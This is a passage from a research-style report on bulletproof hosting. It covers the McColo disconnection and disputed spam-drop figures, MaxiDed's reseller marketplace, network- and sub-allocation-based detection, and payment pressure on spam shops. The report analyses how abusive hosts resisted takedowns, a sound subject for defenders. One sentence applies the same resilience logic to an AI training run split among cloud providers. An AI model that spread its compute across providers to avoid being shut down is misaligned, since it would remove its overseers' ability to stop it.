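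Srizbi's operators found another way to regain control of their botnet. FireEye worked out which domain names the infected computers were likely to try next and registered them before the operators could. It had to keep buying names and eventually gave up because of the cost. By early December the botnet seemed to have a new host, according to MxToolbox's *Spam Volume has Risen Back 37%* (2008). FireEye complained that no process existed for this kind of work. The upstream providers had only needed to stop serving one customer, but keeping the botnets down took new work and money every day, and nobody was responsible for providing them.

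### How much spam fell

Everyone who counted spam saw a fall, but estimates of its size varied widely. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of that year's spam, gives a figure from Postini, Google's email filtering service for businesses. These are the main estimates, some of them from companies that sell spam filters:

| Who counted | What they compared | Fall | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronPort | October average of 190 billion messages a day with 112 billion just after the cutoff | 41% | Computerworld |
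| MX Logic | volume after the cutoff with normal volume | 50% | Claburn |
| SpamCop | previous month's average of 30.1 messages a second with 11.9 over the latest 24 hours | 60% | Claburn |
| Spamhaus | raw attempts to deliver spam | about 60% | Spamhaus |
| Marshal8e6 | overall volume in the days after the cutoff with the volume before | 70% | Hines |
| Postini | volume after the cutoff with previous levels | 70% | Google |

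Linux Pro Magazine's *Silicon Valley Spam-Slinger Knocked out Cold* (2008) attributes a figure of up to 75 percent to IronPort, which is hard to reconcile with IronPort's 41 percent. The magazine may have confused IronPort's figure with McColo's share of all spam, which was commonly estimated at 75 percent at the time.

Much of the variation comes from where each observer counted. Many mail systems first check the sending computer's address against a blocklist of known spam sources and refuse the connection if it matches. Only messages that pass this check reach a filter that examines their content. Spamhaus, which publishes such blocklists, had seen reports ranging from 5 to 90 percent and thought the low figures came from people who counted after the first check.

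A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 spam messages, 900 from botnets and 100 from other sources, and its blocklist stops 95 percent of the botnet messages and none of the others. Then 45 + 100 = 145 messages reach the content filter. If the botnets lose two-thirds of their output, the provider receives 300 + 100 = 400 messages, and 15 + 100 = 115 reach the filter. The spam the provider receives falls by 60 percent, but the spam that reaches the filter falls by only 21 percent.

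Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, tested this on seven weeks of incoming mail, from 6 October to 24 November 2008, at a British Internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Legitimate mail stayed fairly steady, mostly between 1.1 and 1.6 million messages on a weekday, so the fall in spam did not reflect a general fall in email. An early filtering check for non-existent recipients had rejected as many as 900,000 messages on its busiest days before the cutoff, but rejected about 50,000 a day afterwards. Rejections from a blocklist also fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole.

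However, the provider used those two checks for only some of its customers, and the change across all its mail was smaller. The early checks together had stopped between 32 and 56 percent of spam before the cutoff, depending on the day, and stopped about 43 percent afterwards. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) summarised the study as finding a much smaller reduction at the final filter than at the earlier stages, but these shares suggest that the difference depended heavily on the day and the customer. Clayton's data support Spamhaus's explanation for particular checks but do not show that it accounts for the whole range of estimates.

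The size of the measured fall also depended on the baseline. Clayton found that spam volume swung hugely from day to day before the cutoff and much less afterwards, which suggests that a few large senders had caused the swings. Comparing the day after the cutoff with a quiet day would therefore show a much smaller fall than comparing it with a busy one. SpamCop's baseline, a month's average, avoids most of this problem, although its other figure covers a single day. Counts from individual mail servers were even less reliable. Keefer (2008) reported a sudden 50 percent drop in *McColo*, a thread on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list. Another operator reported a fall from 400,000 spam attempts a day to under 40,000, but he said the decline had begun on 5 November, six days before the cutoff, so the cutoff cannot explain all of it.

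The best estimate is that attempts to send spam fell by around 60 percent. SpamCop and Spamhaus both reached that figure, and Spamhaus says it counted spam before any filtering.

### How long the effect lasted

The effect wore off over the winter. By late January 2009, Google reported that spam had risen by 156 percent since November. If it measured that rise from the low point, spam that had fallen to 30 percent of its earlier volume was back to about 77 percent. Hines (2009), in *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well*, noted that the security company Symantec was already seeing as much spam in early February as before the cutoff. Postini's traffic took longer to recover. It first matched the old levels on single days in February, according to BetaNews' *Latest Postini spam stats show the post-McColo calm is over*, but did not hold them for a full week until the second half of March. SpamCop's figures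 also showed a rebound, according to Computerworld's *spam recovers from knockout blow*. The reprieve therefore lasted between three months and a little over four, depending on the source.

DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown*, used a security company's reputation records for sending addresses to study where spam came from. They found that spam fell in 87 percent of the regions that sent it, but total volume recovered and the number of addresses identified as spam sources kept growing.

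Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) suggested that spammers had also learned from the cutoff. They might have built sturdier botnets that sent less spam, or kept their botnets below full capacity to avoid drawing attention to a new host. Google inferred this from how spam volumes recovered.

Later cutoffs reduced spam for less time. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered in less than a month after the provider 3FN went down in 2009, and in two days after another provider, Real Host, was cut off. Anti-spam groups then targeted the botnets instead of the hosts. They crippled Mega-D at the end of 2009 and disrupted several others in early 2010, but overall spam levels hardly changed in the first quarter of 2010 because spammers could rent or build another botnet.

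### When disconnection works

McColo's cutoff worked as well as it did partly because the company had only two upstream providers, so two decisions were enough to take it offline. When it found a third network through a reseller, that network dropped it within about a day. If McColo had had ten upstream providers, its opponents would have needed all ten to agree, and the last one still carrying its traffic could have charged it a high price.

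The abuse was also unusually concentrated. Marshal8e6's researchers said the cutoff was so effective because a few large botnets had come to send most spam, and McColo housed the control servers of three of the biggest. The infected computers were programmed to contact McColo's addresses and could not easily be redirected once it was offline. Spamhaus expected the gangs to have to infect many more computers with software that would contact control servers elsewhere. When Atrivo's customers lost their host, however, spam recovered within three days, so disconnecting a notorious host does not by itself produce a lasting fall in spam.

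The companies that cut off McColo were all selling it connections in the United States, where a newspaper report could embarrass them and complaints reached someone with the authority to act. If Jackson is right about Tiscali, RBN's traffic to the rest of the world went through London, so being based in Russia did not protect it from this kind of pressure. Even a host state that refuses to raid a provider cannot make foreign networks carry the provider's traffic.

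Even so, embarrassment worked slowly. Spamhaus had warned about McColo for several years before a newspaper took up the case. Shadowserver complained that researchers had known about RBN long before anyone acted, and that some had opposed naming it publicly. Surprise probably mattered too. RBN reportedly had two days' notice and soon had new addresses, while McColo took four days to find another connection.

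Danny McPherson of Arbor Networks, a network security company, had told Krebs in 2007 that blocking a bad network "only moves the problem somewhere else". John Bambenek of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on networks, agreed that offenders would move but thought the cost of moving was worth imposing on them. In DShield's *Thoughts on Security Intelligence*, he argued that spam thrived because it was cheap and profitable, and that cutoffs raised its costs and gave defenders time. Spam stayed lower for four months after McColo was cut off, which supports Bambenek, but for only two days after Real Host was, which supports McPherson. Repeated cutoffs could in principle have made hosting steadily more expensive, but the recovery times suggest that spammers' ability to move improved faster than the cost of moving rose. Many hosts also stopped depending on conspicuous networks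 of their own and began to resell servers from ordinary companies.

### A shutdown without a court

Private companies disconnected McColo without a court order, which put it out of business. When Krebs wrote about it a week later, nobody had charged McColo with a crime. A federal official told him that investigators had been looking into the company but had struggled to build a case that would convince a jury it was complicit. The companies that disconnected it had therefore acted on evidence that prosecutors did not yet think was strong enough for a conviction.

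Some network operators were uneasy about the cutoff. In *McColo*, from the same mailing-list thread, Hinckley (2008) asked whether anyone had involved the police beforehand. He feared that the cutoff would make prosecution harder or might have ruined an existing investigation, and he pointed out that the infected computers had not been cleaned. He would have preferred a coordinated operation that closed the connections and arrested the people at the same time. Evron (2008), in *McColo*, thought these points valid but noted that he had also expected Atrivo's cutoff to be a one-off, and had been wrong. In *McColo*, Newman (2008) of the National White Collar Crime Center said that American police mostly act on complaints, and compared the cutoff to a "community lynching", which does not require the police.

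Ferguson, the Trend Micro researcher, replied in the thread that McColo's upstreams were entirely within their rights to end the service if they believed McColo had broken their terms. A hosting company has no general right to a particular supplier, and ending a contract is much milder than a raid. McColo kept its servers and addresses and could still look for another network, as it did that Saturday.

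This is a good answer for any one supplier. It is less convincing when a company has only two suppliers and both leave based on the same reporter's evidence, because the combined effect is close to a closure order without a hearing. The upstream providers were also poorly placed to judge that evidence. Ng told Krebs that Hurricane Electric could not lawfully read its customers' traffic, and that the blocklists it monitored would not have flagged the control servers because those servers sent no spam. Bambenek likened the two providers to a motel owner who rents rooms by the hour and is shocked when the police arrive. He did not believe that either had been unaware of the problem.

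RBN had made a similar complaint the year before. *Controversial Russian Web Hoster Says Critics Are Rogue, Greedy Xenophobe* (Singel, 2007) reported that RBN accused Spamhaus of strong-arming innocent providers into breaking their contracts. Virus Bulletin's *Bulletproof hosting firm claims legitimacy* (2007) reported that RBN considered suing over its place on Spamhaus's list of the worst spam operations. McPherson, who had no sympathy for RBN, had a similar worry. He wanted to know who would decide how much abuse justifies cutting off an entire network, and he thought the job belonged to governments and the police. Terms of service allow a supplier to drop a customer, but they don't specify how much abuse should lead every supplier to do so.

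## Reselling legitimate servers: how bulletproof hosting outlived disconnection

McColo's upstream providers could take it offline because it announced its own addresses from its own network. Anyone who objected to its customers knew which network to complain about and which companies carried its traffic. Many later hosts instead rented servers from ordinary hosting companies, and at least one large host, MaxiDed, had other people do the renting. Each change moved more of the takedown risk away from the host.

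### A host with its own network

A host that owns its servers and IP addresses bears most of the takedown risk. If its upstream providers disconnect it, it loses its whole business at once, no matter which customer caused the complaints. Other networks can also block all of its addresses with little disruption, because few of their users want anything hosted there.

*Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) shows how this exposure affected one such host, an unnamed company with its own data center in the Netherlands, using records that Dutch investigators copied in 2020. Over nine years, the company received 1.3 million abuse reports and warned the customer concerned in 2.6 percent of cases, or 9.7 percent excluding copyright complaints. It mostly acted when the sender could hurt it. When Spamhaus reported a botnet's control server, the company warned the customer 84 percent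 of the time and allowed six hours to fix the problem. It rarely acted on the reports from Fail2Ban, a program that automatically reports failed login attempts, though it received at least 57,000 of them.

Spamhaus had this influence because it could escalate its listings. It starts by listing a single IP address, and if the spam continues, it can list the surrounding block and eventually the host's entire network. Mail systems that use the list then reject email from the host's innocent customers too. In December 2011, the company told one customer that it had ignored the early listings, but that thousands of people could no longer send email because of him. It also sent 93 warnings after complaints that came through Level 3, a network it peered with, possibly because it feared losing the connection. Still, Bijmans and colleagues found only four customers whose contracts the company ended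 for abuse, all over denial-of-service attacks.

### A reseller with many suppliers

Large hosting companies run reseller programmes, in which a small firm rents servers in bulk at a discount and rents them out again under its own name. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, 2017) described how bulletproof hosts used these programmes. The researchers joined two programmes under an invented identity and had servers within days, and neither provider checked much beyond a phone number.

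If one supplier ends its contract with a bulletproof reseller, the reseller loses those servers and has to move the customers on them, but its servers elsewhere keep running. The supplier also bears some of the risk, because the complaints and bad reputation attach to its IP addresses. Blocking the supplier's whole network works badly against this arrangement because it also blocks the supplier's lawful customers.

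Alrwais and colleagues checked which networks 30,000 blocklisted addresses belonged to in July 2016. Only 50 of the addresses were in networks with a reputation bad enough to count as bulletproof. The threshold was strict: a network had to score at least as badly as the average of the hundred worst. The figure therefore probably understates how much abuse still came from dedicated networks. Even so, blocking every network that met the threshold would have stopped almost none of the abuse in the sample.

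### MaxiDed's marketplace

MaxiDed was a company registered in Dominica, with no autonomous system or IP addresses of its own. It seems to have started as a small ordinary host, and from 2011 it openly advertised servers that allowed certain kinds of abuse. Fourteen outside merchants supplied most of these servers. They listed machines belonging to legitimate hosting companies, often copying the offers from those companies' auction pages, and ticked which of twelve kinds of abuse each machine allowed. When a customer ordered a server, MaxiDed took the payment, kept 20 percent, and passed the rest to the merchant, who then rented the machine. The customer dealt only with MaxiDed and did not know the merchant existed.

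Police seized MaxiDed's servers in May 2018 and arrested two men alleged to be the company's owner and its administrator. Dutch investigators restored its administrative database and gave Noroozian and colleagues access. The researchers had to establish that the operators had not falsified the database, which covered more than seven years. Their best evidence was data from a police wiretap, which had run on the same system for over two years and agreed with the database. Every offer in archived copies of MaxiDed's website from 2015 to 2018 was also in the database, and the recorded prices of more than 50 offers matched what the suppliers charged.

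The check on payments was weaker. The researchers compared ten days of payments through one service with that service's own records for a single account, and matched 17 of 31. The rest may have gone through other accounts. About 3 percent of server orders referred to offers missing from the database. Most of the gaps date from 2011 and 2012, so they probably make little difference to the findings about later years.

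MaxiDed's merchants listed 14,931 abuse-tolerant offers over the period, and customers bought about a fifth of them. The servers came from 394 upstream hosting companies. Fifteen of these companies supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers sold, and 57 supplied 80 percent.

The fifteen companies were probably not a chokepoint. McColo's opponents had to persuade only two companies, and persuading fifteen would still have been manageable, but the merchants already had accounts at hundreds of others and could have moved their orders there. Only five of the fifteen supplied both of the leading merchants, which suggests that none offered anything the merchants could not get elsewhere. The unsold offers also suggest that MaxiDed had plenty of servers but too few customers, so it could have lost many suppliers before customers noticed a shortage.

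Two merchants made 89 percent of MaxiDed's abuse-tolerant offers. Their share of sales was probably 70 percent. The study reports both 70 and 94 percent, but it also gives 94 percent as the combined share of five merchants. Stopping those two would have cut off most of MaxiDed's supply, but nobody outside the company could have identified them. The seizure probably did them little harm. They may have lost money that MaxiDed owed them, but they could take their offers to another marketplace.

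### Why customers accepted takedowns

The upstream companies did act on complaints. They switched off 2,656 of MaxiDed's servers before the lease ended, at the expense of customers who had paid in advance. The database shows how much time customers typically lost:

| Riskiest use the server allowed | Median monthly price | Median lease | Switched off early | Median days lost when switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
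| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 10 |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated software, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 23 |
| Chained private connections and dedicated file-sharing servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 28 |
| Gambling, link spam, counterfeit medicines, ignoring copyright notices | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 13 |
| Scanning the Internet for open machines | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 3 |
| Sending traffic with a false source address | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 6 |

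Customers with the riskiest uses rented for about a month at a time, so they had little prepaid time to lose. Someone who paid $174 for a month and lost six days lost about $35 in rent. If this happened in 19 percent of leases, the average cost was under $7 a lease, or about 4 percent of the rent. This estimate is rough because it combines medians and leaves out the work of moving, but it shows why customers could treat a takedown as an ordinary business expense.

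For more money, MaxiDed would also reduce the inconvenience of being cut off. When an upstream company blocked one customer's address, the staff assigned another and reinstalled the server, even though the customer admitted running attacks from it. They asked another customer for a $300 "abuse fee" to switch a suspended server back on. Blocklists added little to the risk, since in 2017 the most effective one the researchers checked flagged 40 of the 906 addresses on which MaxiDed's customers hosted websites.

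This approach works only if each server does a small job that can restart elsewhere. An AI training run split among cloud providers would have to meet the same condition.

### Low prices and thin margins

The Russian Business Network charged roughly ten times the usual price for a server, but MaxiDed's typical markup was far smaller. The median price of a physical server was $146 a month if abuse was allowed and $95 if it was not, a markup of 54 percent. For virtual servers, which are shares of a physical machine, the medians were $35 and $25, a markup of 40 percent. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that prices stayed low because merchants were competing with one another and offered more servers than customers wanted, and because customers bore the cost of takedowns.

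MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over seven years and paid $3.1 million to merchants and upstream companies. The remaining $280,000 or so also had to cover staff, offices and equipment, so the real profit was much smaller. If MaxiDed had paid these suppliers 9 percent more without raising its prices, nothing would have been left. It was already losing money in 2017 and in the months of 2018 before the seizure.

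This is why the researchers think raising a host's costs might work where cutting off its suppliers would not. They suggest a credible threat of prosecution could raise those costs. MaxiDed advertised on the open web and discussed abuse with customers by live chat. A host that had to hide would spend more on security and probably find fewer customers.

MaxiDed's operators also ran DepFile, a file-sharing site that was a major distributor of child sexual abuse material. DepFile rented its servers through MaxiDed but never paid, and its debt reached about $400,000. If it had paid, MaxiDed's surplus would have been about $680,000. DepFile itself made nearly $4.4 million, and the researchers speculate that MaxiDed was worth more to its owners as a source of cheap servers than as a business. If so, they might have kept MaxiDed open at a loss, at least for a while.

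The effect of higher costs would also depend on how many hosts had to pay them. If only one host's costs rose, its customers could go to a competitor. If every upstream company checked its customers more carefully, all bulletproof hosts would have to charge more, and some customers would pay. Those who wanted to send traffic with a false source address already paid about three and a half times the price of a server that allowed no abuse. Higher costs would more likely drive out file sharers, who paid only a tenth to a third more than the no-abuse price.

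### Detecting a host that has no network

Defenders first tried to find bulletproof hosts by scoring whole networks. *ASwatch* (Konte, Perdisci and Feamster, 2015) proposed a reputation system that could identify bulletproof networks for police to take down. The system examines how a network connects to others, on the premise that malicious networks change their routes often to avoid detection, and that other networks can observe those changes even if nobody has reported abuse. According to a summary from ICS-FORTH, a Greek research institute, ASwatch detected up to 93 percent of known malicious networks while wrongly flagging 5 percent of legitimate ones. CIRCL's *BGP Ranking used as key evaluation reference in an international academic paper* (2015) reports that over nearly three years, ASwatch found about 72 percent of the malicious networks, compared with about 34 percent for BGP Ranking,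 an older system that scores networks by the abuse seen on their addresses.

An error rate of 5 percent matters when nearly all networks are legitimate. BGP Ranking scored about 42,000 networks, and 5 percent of those is about 2,100, probably far more than the number of bulletproof networks. Investigators can use a score like this to decide where to look, but it is a poor basis for automatic blocking.

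Bijmans and colleagues also found some of the warning signs at reputable companies. At the Dutch host, 43 percent of route announcements lasted less than half a year, but at three reputable hosts the share was between 47 and 81 percent. The study compared only seven companies, including three others with bad reputations. That is too few to refute ASwatch, which combines several signals, but the comparison does show that short-lived routes alone are weak evidence.

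Methods that score whole networks cannot score a bulletproof host that has no network of its own, so Alrwais and colleagues looked for smaller units inside legitimate networks. A hosting company that rents a block of addresses to a reseller can record the rental in Whois, the public register of who holds which addresses. Such a block is called a sub-allocation. Suppose a company has 65,536 addresses and rents 256 of them to a reseller, and 100 of the reseller's addresses host malware. Those 100 are only 0.15 percent of the company's addresses but 39 percent of the reseller's block, so the malware is much easier to notice when the block is examined separately.

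The researchers trained a program to recognise malicious blocks from 14 features, such as how quickly website names came and went. They tested it on blocks they had already labelled as malicious or clean. It found 98 percent of the malicious ones, and only 1.5 percent of the blocks it flagged were clean. In nine months of records, it flagged 39,000 blocks in 3,200 networks.

The method assumes that hosting companies record their sub-allocations honestly. Alrwais and colleagues thought most of the companies they looked at did. They also thought a company that stopped doing so might be complicit, which could justify action against the whole company.

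Noroozian and colleagues used MaxiDed's database to test this assumption. From the 57 companies behind 80 percent of its abuse-tolerant servers, they picked 22 reputable ones, which were more likely to keep good records. They looked up ten servers at each. Only 24 percent of the 220 servers were in a recorded sub-allocation, and none of the records named MaxiDed. Some of the named customers may have been honest resellers who unknowingly sold to a merchant. Any abuse from the other 76 percent counted against the upstream company as a whole, where it was too diluted to notice.

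Most of the companies had probably done nothing wrong. As far as the researchers could tell, the merchants had usually rented servers as ordinary retail customers, so the companies had no reseller to record. A missing record is therefore not good evidence of complicity, and the fallback that Alrwais and colleagues proposed would often punish the wrong company. Their 98 percent figure also doesn't cover servers like these, because they tested only blocks in the register.

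The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Alrwais and colleagues found that 80 percent of blocklisted addresses were in sub-allocations, but only 43 percent of those sub-allocations had an identifiable customer managing them. Multiplying the two gives about a third of the addresses, not far above MaxiDed's 24 percent. Searching sub-allocations can probably still find many bulletproof resellers, but it misses most servers sold through a marketplace like MaxiDed's.

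### Reselling in 2025 and 2026

Reselling still seems to be the main form of bulletproof hosting, although nobody has published a good count. Spamhaus's *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025) reports that most of the active bulletproof hosts Spamhaus tracks now split their business among separate companies and get what they need through reseller schemes. It gives no numbers, and Spamhaus may overlook hosts that hide well. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, by the Internet-scanning company Censys, also says that many operators rely on resellers, but it warns that no reliable list of bulletproof hosts exists and that outsiders have to infer a host's intent.

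The hosts Arnold describes differ from MaxiDed. One defunct host in the Netherlands owned some of its servers but kept them in another company's data center, bought its internet connection through that company, and leased its IP addresses from several brokers. It operated behind a disposable American shell company with anonymous directors. When somebody complained about such a host, each company could say that another was responsible. Arnold reports no marketplace with outside merchants, so MaxiDed's model may have been unusual even if renting has become normal.

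Address brokers are the biggest change since McColo, which kept its own addresses when it lost its connection and could use them again through another network. A host that leases addresses can lease others if a broker takes them back or police seize them, and Arnold says several hosts have moved from broker to broker in this way. He thinks this would defeat proposals to freeze a host's addresses. Some hosts, however, want to keep the addresses they have. In August 2025, Spamhaus saw an American host buy addresses it had previously rented.

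Disposable servers do not suit every customer. Trend Micro's *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting Services Used by Criminals* distinguishes customers who need a server briefly, to scan networks or send phishing emails, from those who need stable hosting for an operation's central systems. The second group has more reason to pay for a host that can keep the same machines online.

Some bulletproof hosts still run their own networks. The company that Bijmans and colleagues studied was still operating in 2025, and its customers included resellers. One reseller drew more than 18,000 reports of malware, phishing and break-in attempts without losing its servers. Arnold describes what is probably the same company, a long-running Dutch host with its own data center that authorities raided in 2020. He says it has since largely cleared out malware and phishing and kept to pirated films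 and similar material, which attracts less attention.

Arnold now regards owning a data center as a liability for a bulletproof host, because moving it is slow and expensive once investigators know where it is. He expects hosts that rent to do well where police pressure is high, and hosts with their own networks to last mainly where it is low, especially in Russia. Some hosts with their own networks have also learned from McColo's mistake and buy connections from several large carriers that ask few questions.

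## Pressure on payments

MaxiDed's merchants rented servers from 394 companies, but 83 percent of its revenue came through two payment methods, WebMoney and Bitcoin. An opponent who cannot persuade hundreds of suppliers to refuse a host might therefore do better to target its payments.

A host can lose income because its customers have no way to pay it, or because they cannot collect money from their own buyers and so have no reason to keep renting servers. Most of the good evidence is about the second case and comes from studies of illicit shops that advertised through spam.

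### One card payment

On 27 October 2010 a botnet called Grum sent an email advertising Viagra. In their 2011 study *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed its link to a shop called Pharmacy Express. The shop's domain name came from a Russian registrar, its web server was in Brazil, and its payment page was on a machine in Turkey. The buyer's card payment went to Azerigazbank, a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later a package arrived from a supplier in Chennai.

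A card payment like this one involves five parties: the buyer, the bank that issued the buyer's card, a card network such as Visa, the seller's bank, and the seller. The buyer types in a card number, and the seller passes it to its bank with the price. The seller's bank then asks the buyer's bank for approval through the card network. The request identifies the seller's bank and its country, and includes a code for the type of business, such as 5912 for a pharmacy. If the buyer's bank approves, it sets the money aside and usually sends it to the seller's bank about a day later.

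Three of the five parties can stop the payment. The buyer's bank can decline it based on the seller's business code or bank, but this protects only its own cardholders. The seller's bank can close the seller's account, which stops all card sales until the seller finds another bank. The card network can fine or expel the seller's bank. Expulsion would end all of the bank's card business, so the bank has a strong reason to drop one troublesome client.

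A seller can replace a lost server or domain name quickly because the supplier risks very little, but a bank risks more. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains that buyers can dispute a charge months later, and if the seller has disappeared by then, the seller's bank has to cover the refund. Many banks therefore refuse risky businesses. Middlemen who accept them may charge 10 percent or more of each sale, while an ordinary shop might pay under 2 percent. Risky sellers also commonly have 10 percent of their revenue held back for three to six months. A seller that takes $1 million a month would have $600,000 locked up under a six-month holdback, and could lose all of it if the bank closed the account over a complaint.

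### Three banks behind most of the spam

Levchenko and colleagues wanted to know which of a spam shop's suppliers would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010 and visited the sites with automated browsers. They traced shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software to 45 sales organisations, called affiliate programmes. A programme runs the shops, handles payment and delivery, and pays spammers a commission for bringing in buyers.

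They then tried to buy something from each of the main programmes, using a new prepaid Visa card for each order. The card issuer approved 76 of the 120 attempts, and 56 went through to final payment. The issuer gave the researchers its records, which identified the bank that had taken each payment and showed only a little over a dozen banks in total.

| What the shops needed | Largest supplier and its share | Cost or time to replace |
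|---|---|---|
| Domain names | NauNet, a Russian registrar: almost 40% | under $1 each in bulk |
| Web servers | Evolva, a Romanian network: over 10% | from about $30 a month for a virtual bulletproof server |
| Bank account for card payments | Azerigazbank: over 60% | several days to weeks, plus setup fees |

Three banks together served the programmes behind more than 95 percent of the spam. The percentage measures spam rather than sales, so a programme that sent a lot of spam but sold little would count heavily. It also depends on the assumption that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, which the test orders supported with two exceptions.

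NauNet had a large share of the domain names, but it was not a chokepoint because shops could buy new names elsewhere for almost nothing. Banks were fewer and took longer to replace. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the main study and found that many programmes had changed banks. Only one of those banks had not appeared in the main study, and it was also in Azerbaijan. Few banks therefore seemed willing to take this business, although a programme that lost one could still find another.

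Pressing each foreign bank directly would have been slow, and the sales may not have been illegal in the banks' own countries. The researchers suggested that the buyers' American card issuers could instead refuse certain kinds of online purchase when the money was going to a listed bank. A few test purchases would be enough to update the list faster than a seller could open a new account.

### What happened when brand owners complained

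In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk sellers and raised its fines. Brand owners also agreed a complaints procedure with the card networks. A company that found someone selling fakes of its products would make a test purchase and send the evidence to the card network. The network would identify the seller's bank and tell it to deal with the account or face a fine.

McCoy and colleagues tested the effect on 25 programmes that sold medicines and 15 that sold pirated software. Over two years they attempted 676 orders, and 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In nearly all cases, the account named in a complaint stopped appearing within 30 days.

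For each account that disappeared, the researchers checked what happened to their next order from the same programme. The table groups their results by whether the account had received a complaint:

| Next order | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
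| No further order succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints mostly made sellers change banks. Programmes selling medicines were no more likely to stop taking payments after losing an account to a complaint than after losing one for another reason. Software programmes stopped more often after complaints, but with only 16 accounts the difference could be due to chance. The table probably understates the effect of complaints, because it compares programmes only after they lost an account and doesn't count how many accounts would have stayed open without a complaint.

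Other evidence suggests that the software campaign did far more damage than these numbers can show. One large software company complained about every programme, and complained again whenever a programme found a new account. In late November 2011 the programme OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Someone on a Russian-language forum soon announced that all the software programmes had closed, but two kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products and continuing to sell pirated copies of everyone else's. McCoy and colleagues think the company's persistence made the campaign effective, because even a bank that specialised in risky clients would not want one that was certain to bring more complaints.

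The medicine sellers had more money and faced a less thorough campaign. PharmCash, a mid-sized programme, had accounts at two banks when complaints arrived in November 2011. Both accounts closed within two months, and PharmCash opened another at each bank. A second round of complaints seems to have closed those as well, and PharmCash moved to two Chinese banks. Switching was still expensive, and one advertiser complained in March 2012 that "Visa is burning us with napalm." A programme lost sales while it looked for a new bank and often had to give up its holdback, which could exceed $1 million.

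Many sellers tried to stop investigators from completing test purchases. Some telephoned new customers, and others demanded a copy of a driving licence or a prescription. These checks also deterred real buyers. After one programme began asking for photo identification, an advertiser reported that only about a tenth of his orders were going through.

Sellers also began to lie about what they sold. In 2010, close to 90 percent of the researchers' medicine purchases carried a pharmacy code, but by 2012 around half were labelled as something else, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. These accounts tended not to last, because a false label breaks the card network's rules whatever the product, and a bank could close the account without waiting for a brand owner to complain. A few programmes that lost card payments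 tried PayPal, Western Union or Bitcoin, apparently with little success.

Neither study measured the effect on the hosts. Shops that close no longer need servers, so some hosts must have lost a few customers because of the software campaign. But many other customers of bulletproof hosts, such as botnet operators who steal bank passwords, don't need an account to accept card payments.

### Offshore gambling

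Gambling, HavenCo's main source of customers, is also the best-known case of a government restricting payments to businesses it could not easily reach. Levchenko and colleagues cited this case as a precedent for their proposal. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which the United States passed in 2006, prohibits gambling businesses from knowingly accepting most kinds of payment for illegal online bets. Later regulations required banks and card networks to have procedures for blocking such payments. Because gambling has its own business code, an American bank can decline a payment without knowing anything else about the site.

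PartyGaming, a poker company listed in London, stopped taking American players' money as soon as the law was signed, more than three years before banks had to comply with the regulations. It was probably responding to the threat of prosecution rather than to declined cards. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed in the American market. In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged people who ran them with disguising players' deposits as purchases from sham online shops, much as the medicine sellers were disguising theirs. Both sites had kept serving Americans for more than four years after the law was signed, so blocking payments had not been enough to drive them out.

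Antigua and Barbuda, which licensed many gambling sites, challenged the American ban on remote betting at the World Trade Organization and largely won in 2005. Arbitrators later allowed it to retaliate by suspending up to $21 million a year in intellectual property obligations to the United States, but the ruling could not force American banks to approve payments to the sites. A host state may therefore win a legal dispute and still be unable to restore the income of the businesses it shelters.

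### MaxiDed's own income

Noroozian and colleagues could see how MaxiDed itself collected money. It offered 23 payment methods over seven years. Customers never used three of them, MaxiDed withdrew eight others, and the remaining 12 were still available when police shut it down. PayPal became much harder to use during 2015, and MaxiDed had stopped accepting it by early 2018. The database does not show whether PayPal refused MaxiDed's business or the operators limited its use because they expected a refusal.

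WebMoney, an online payment service popular in Russia, remained available to MaxiDed throughout. MaxiDed took in about $1.49 million through WebMoney, $1.32 million in Bitcoin, and less than $0.6 million through all other methods combined. It also relied on WebMoney to pay the merchants who supplied it, since the only other service it used for this was a smaller one called Epayments. Noroozian and colleagues think that action by WebMoney could have disrupted the company in its earlier years. This is plausible, but WebMoney never tried it. It did supply account records after a legal demand from the Dutch police.

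Bitcoin payments rose sharply at the end of 2013, and MaxiDed added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017. The researchers see the move to cryptocurrency as an attempt to reduce MaxiDed's dependence on companies that could refuse to serve it. That explanation fits the later additions better than the first move to Bitcoin, which came well before the trouble with PayPal and may have happened because customers found Bitcoin convenient. By 2018 Bitcoin was on course to overtake WebMoney as the largest source of revenue.

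MaxiDed's margins were so thin that higher payment fees could also have hurt it. A 10 percent fee, which some card processors charge high-risk sellers, would have come to about $340,000 over the seven years, more than MaxiDed's whole surplus.

Services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee provide a more direct test of payment pressure. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that action against their payment accounts could limit their activity and made accepting payments riskier. However, Noroozian and colleagues cite a later study of one such service that lost its regulated payment channel and switched to cryptocurrency, after which it was less profitable but still made money. Pirated software had sold badly for Bitcoin in 2012, when few ordinary shoppers had any. People who rent attack tools or servers are presumably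 more willing to learn how to use Bitcoin.

### Payments that can be followed

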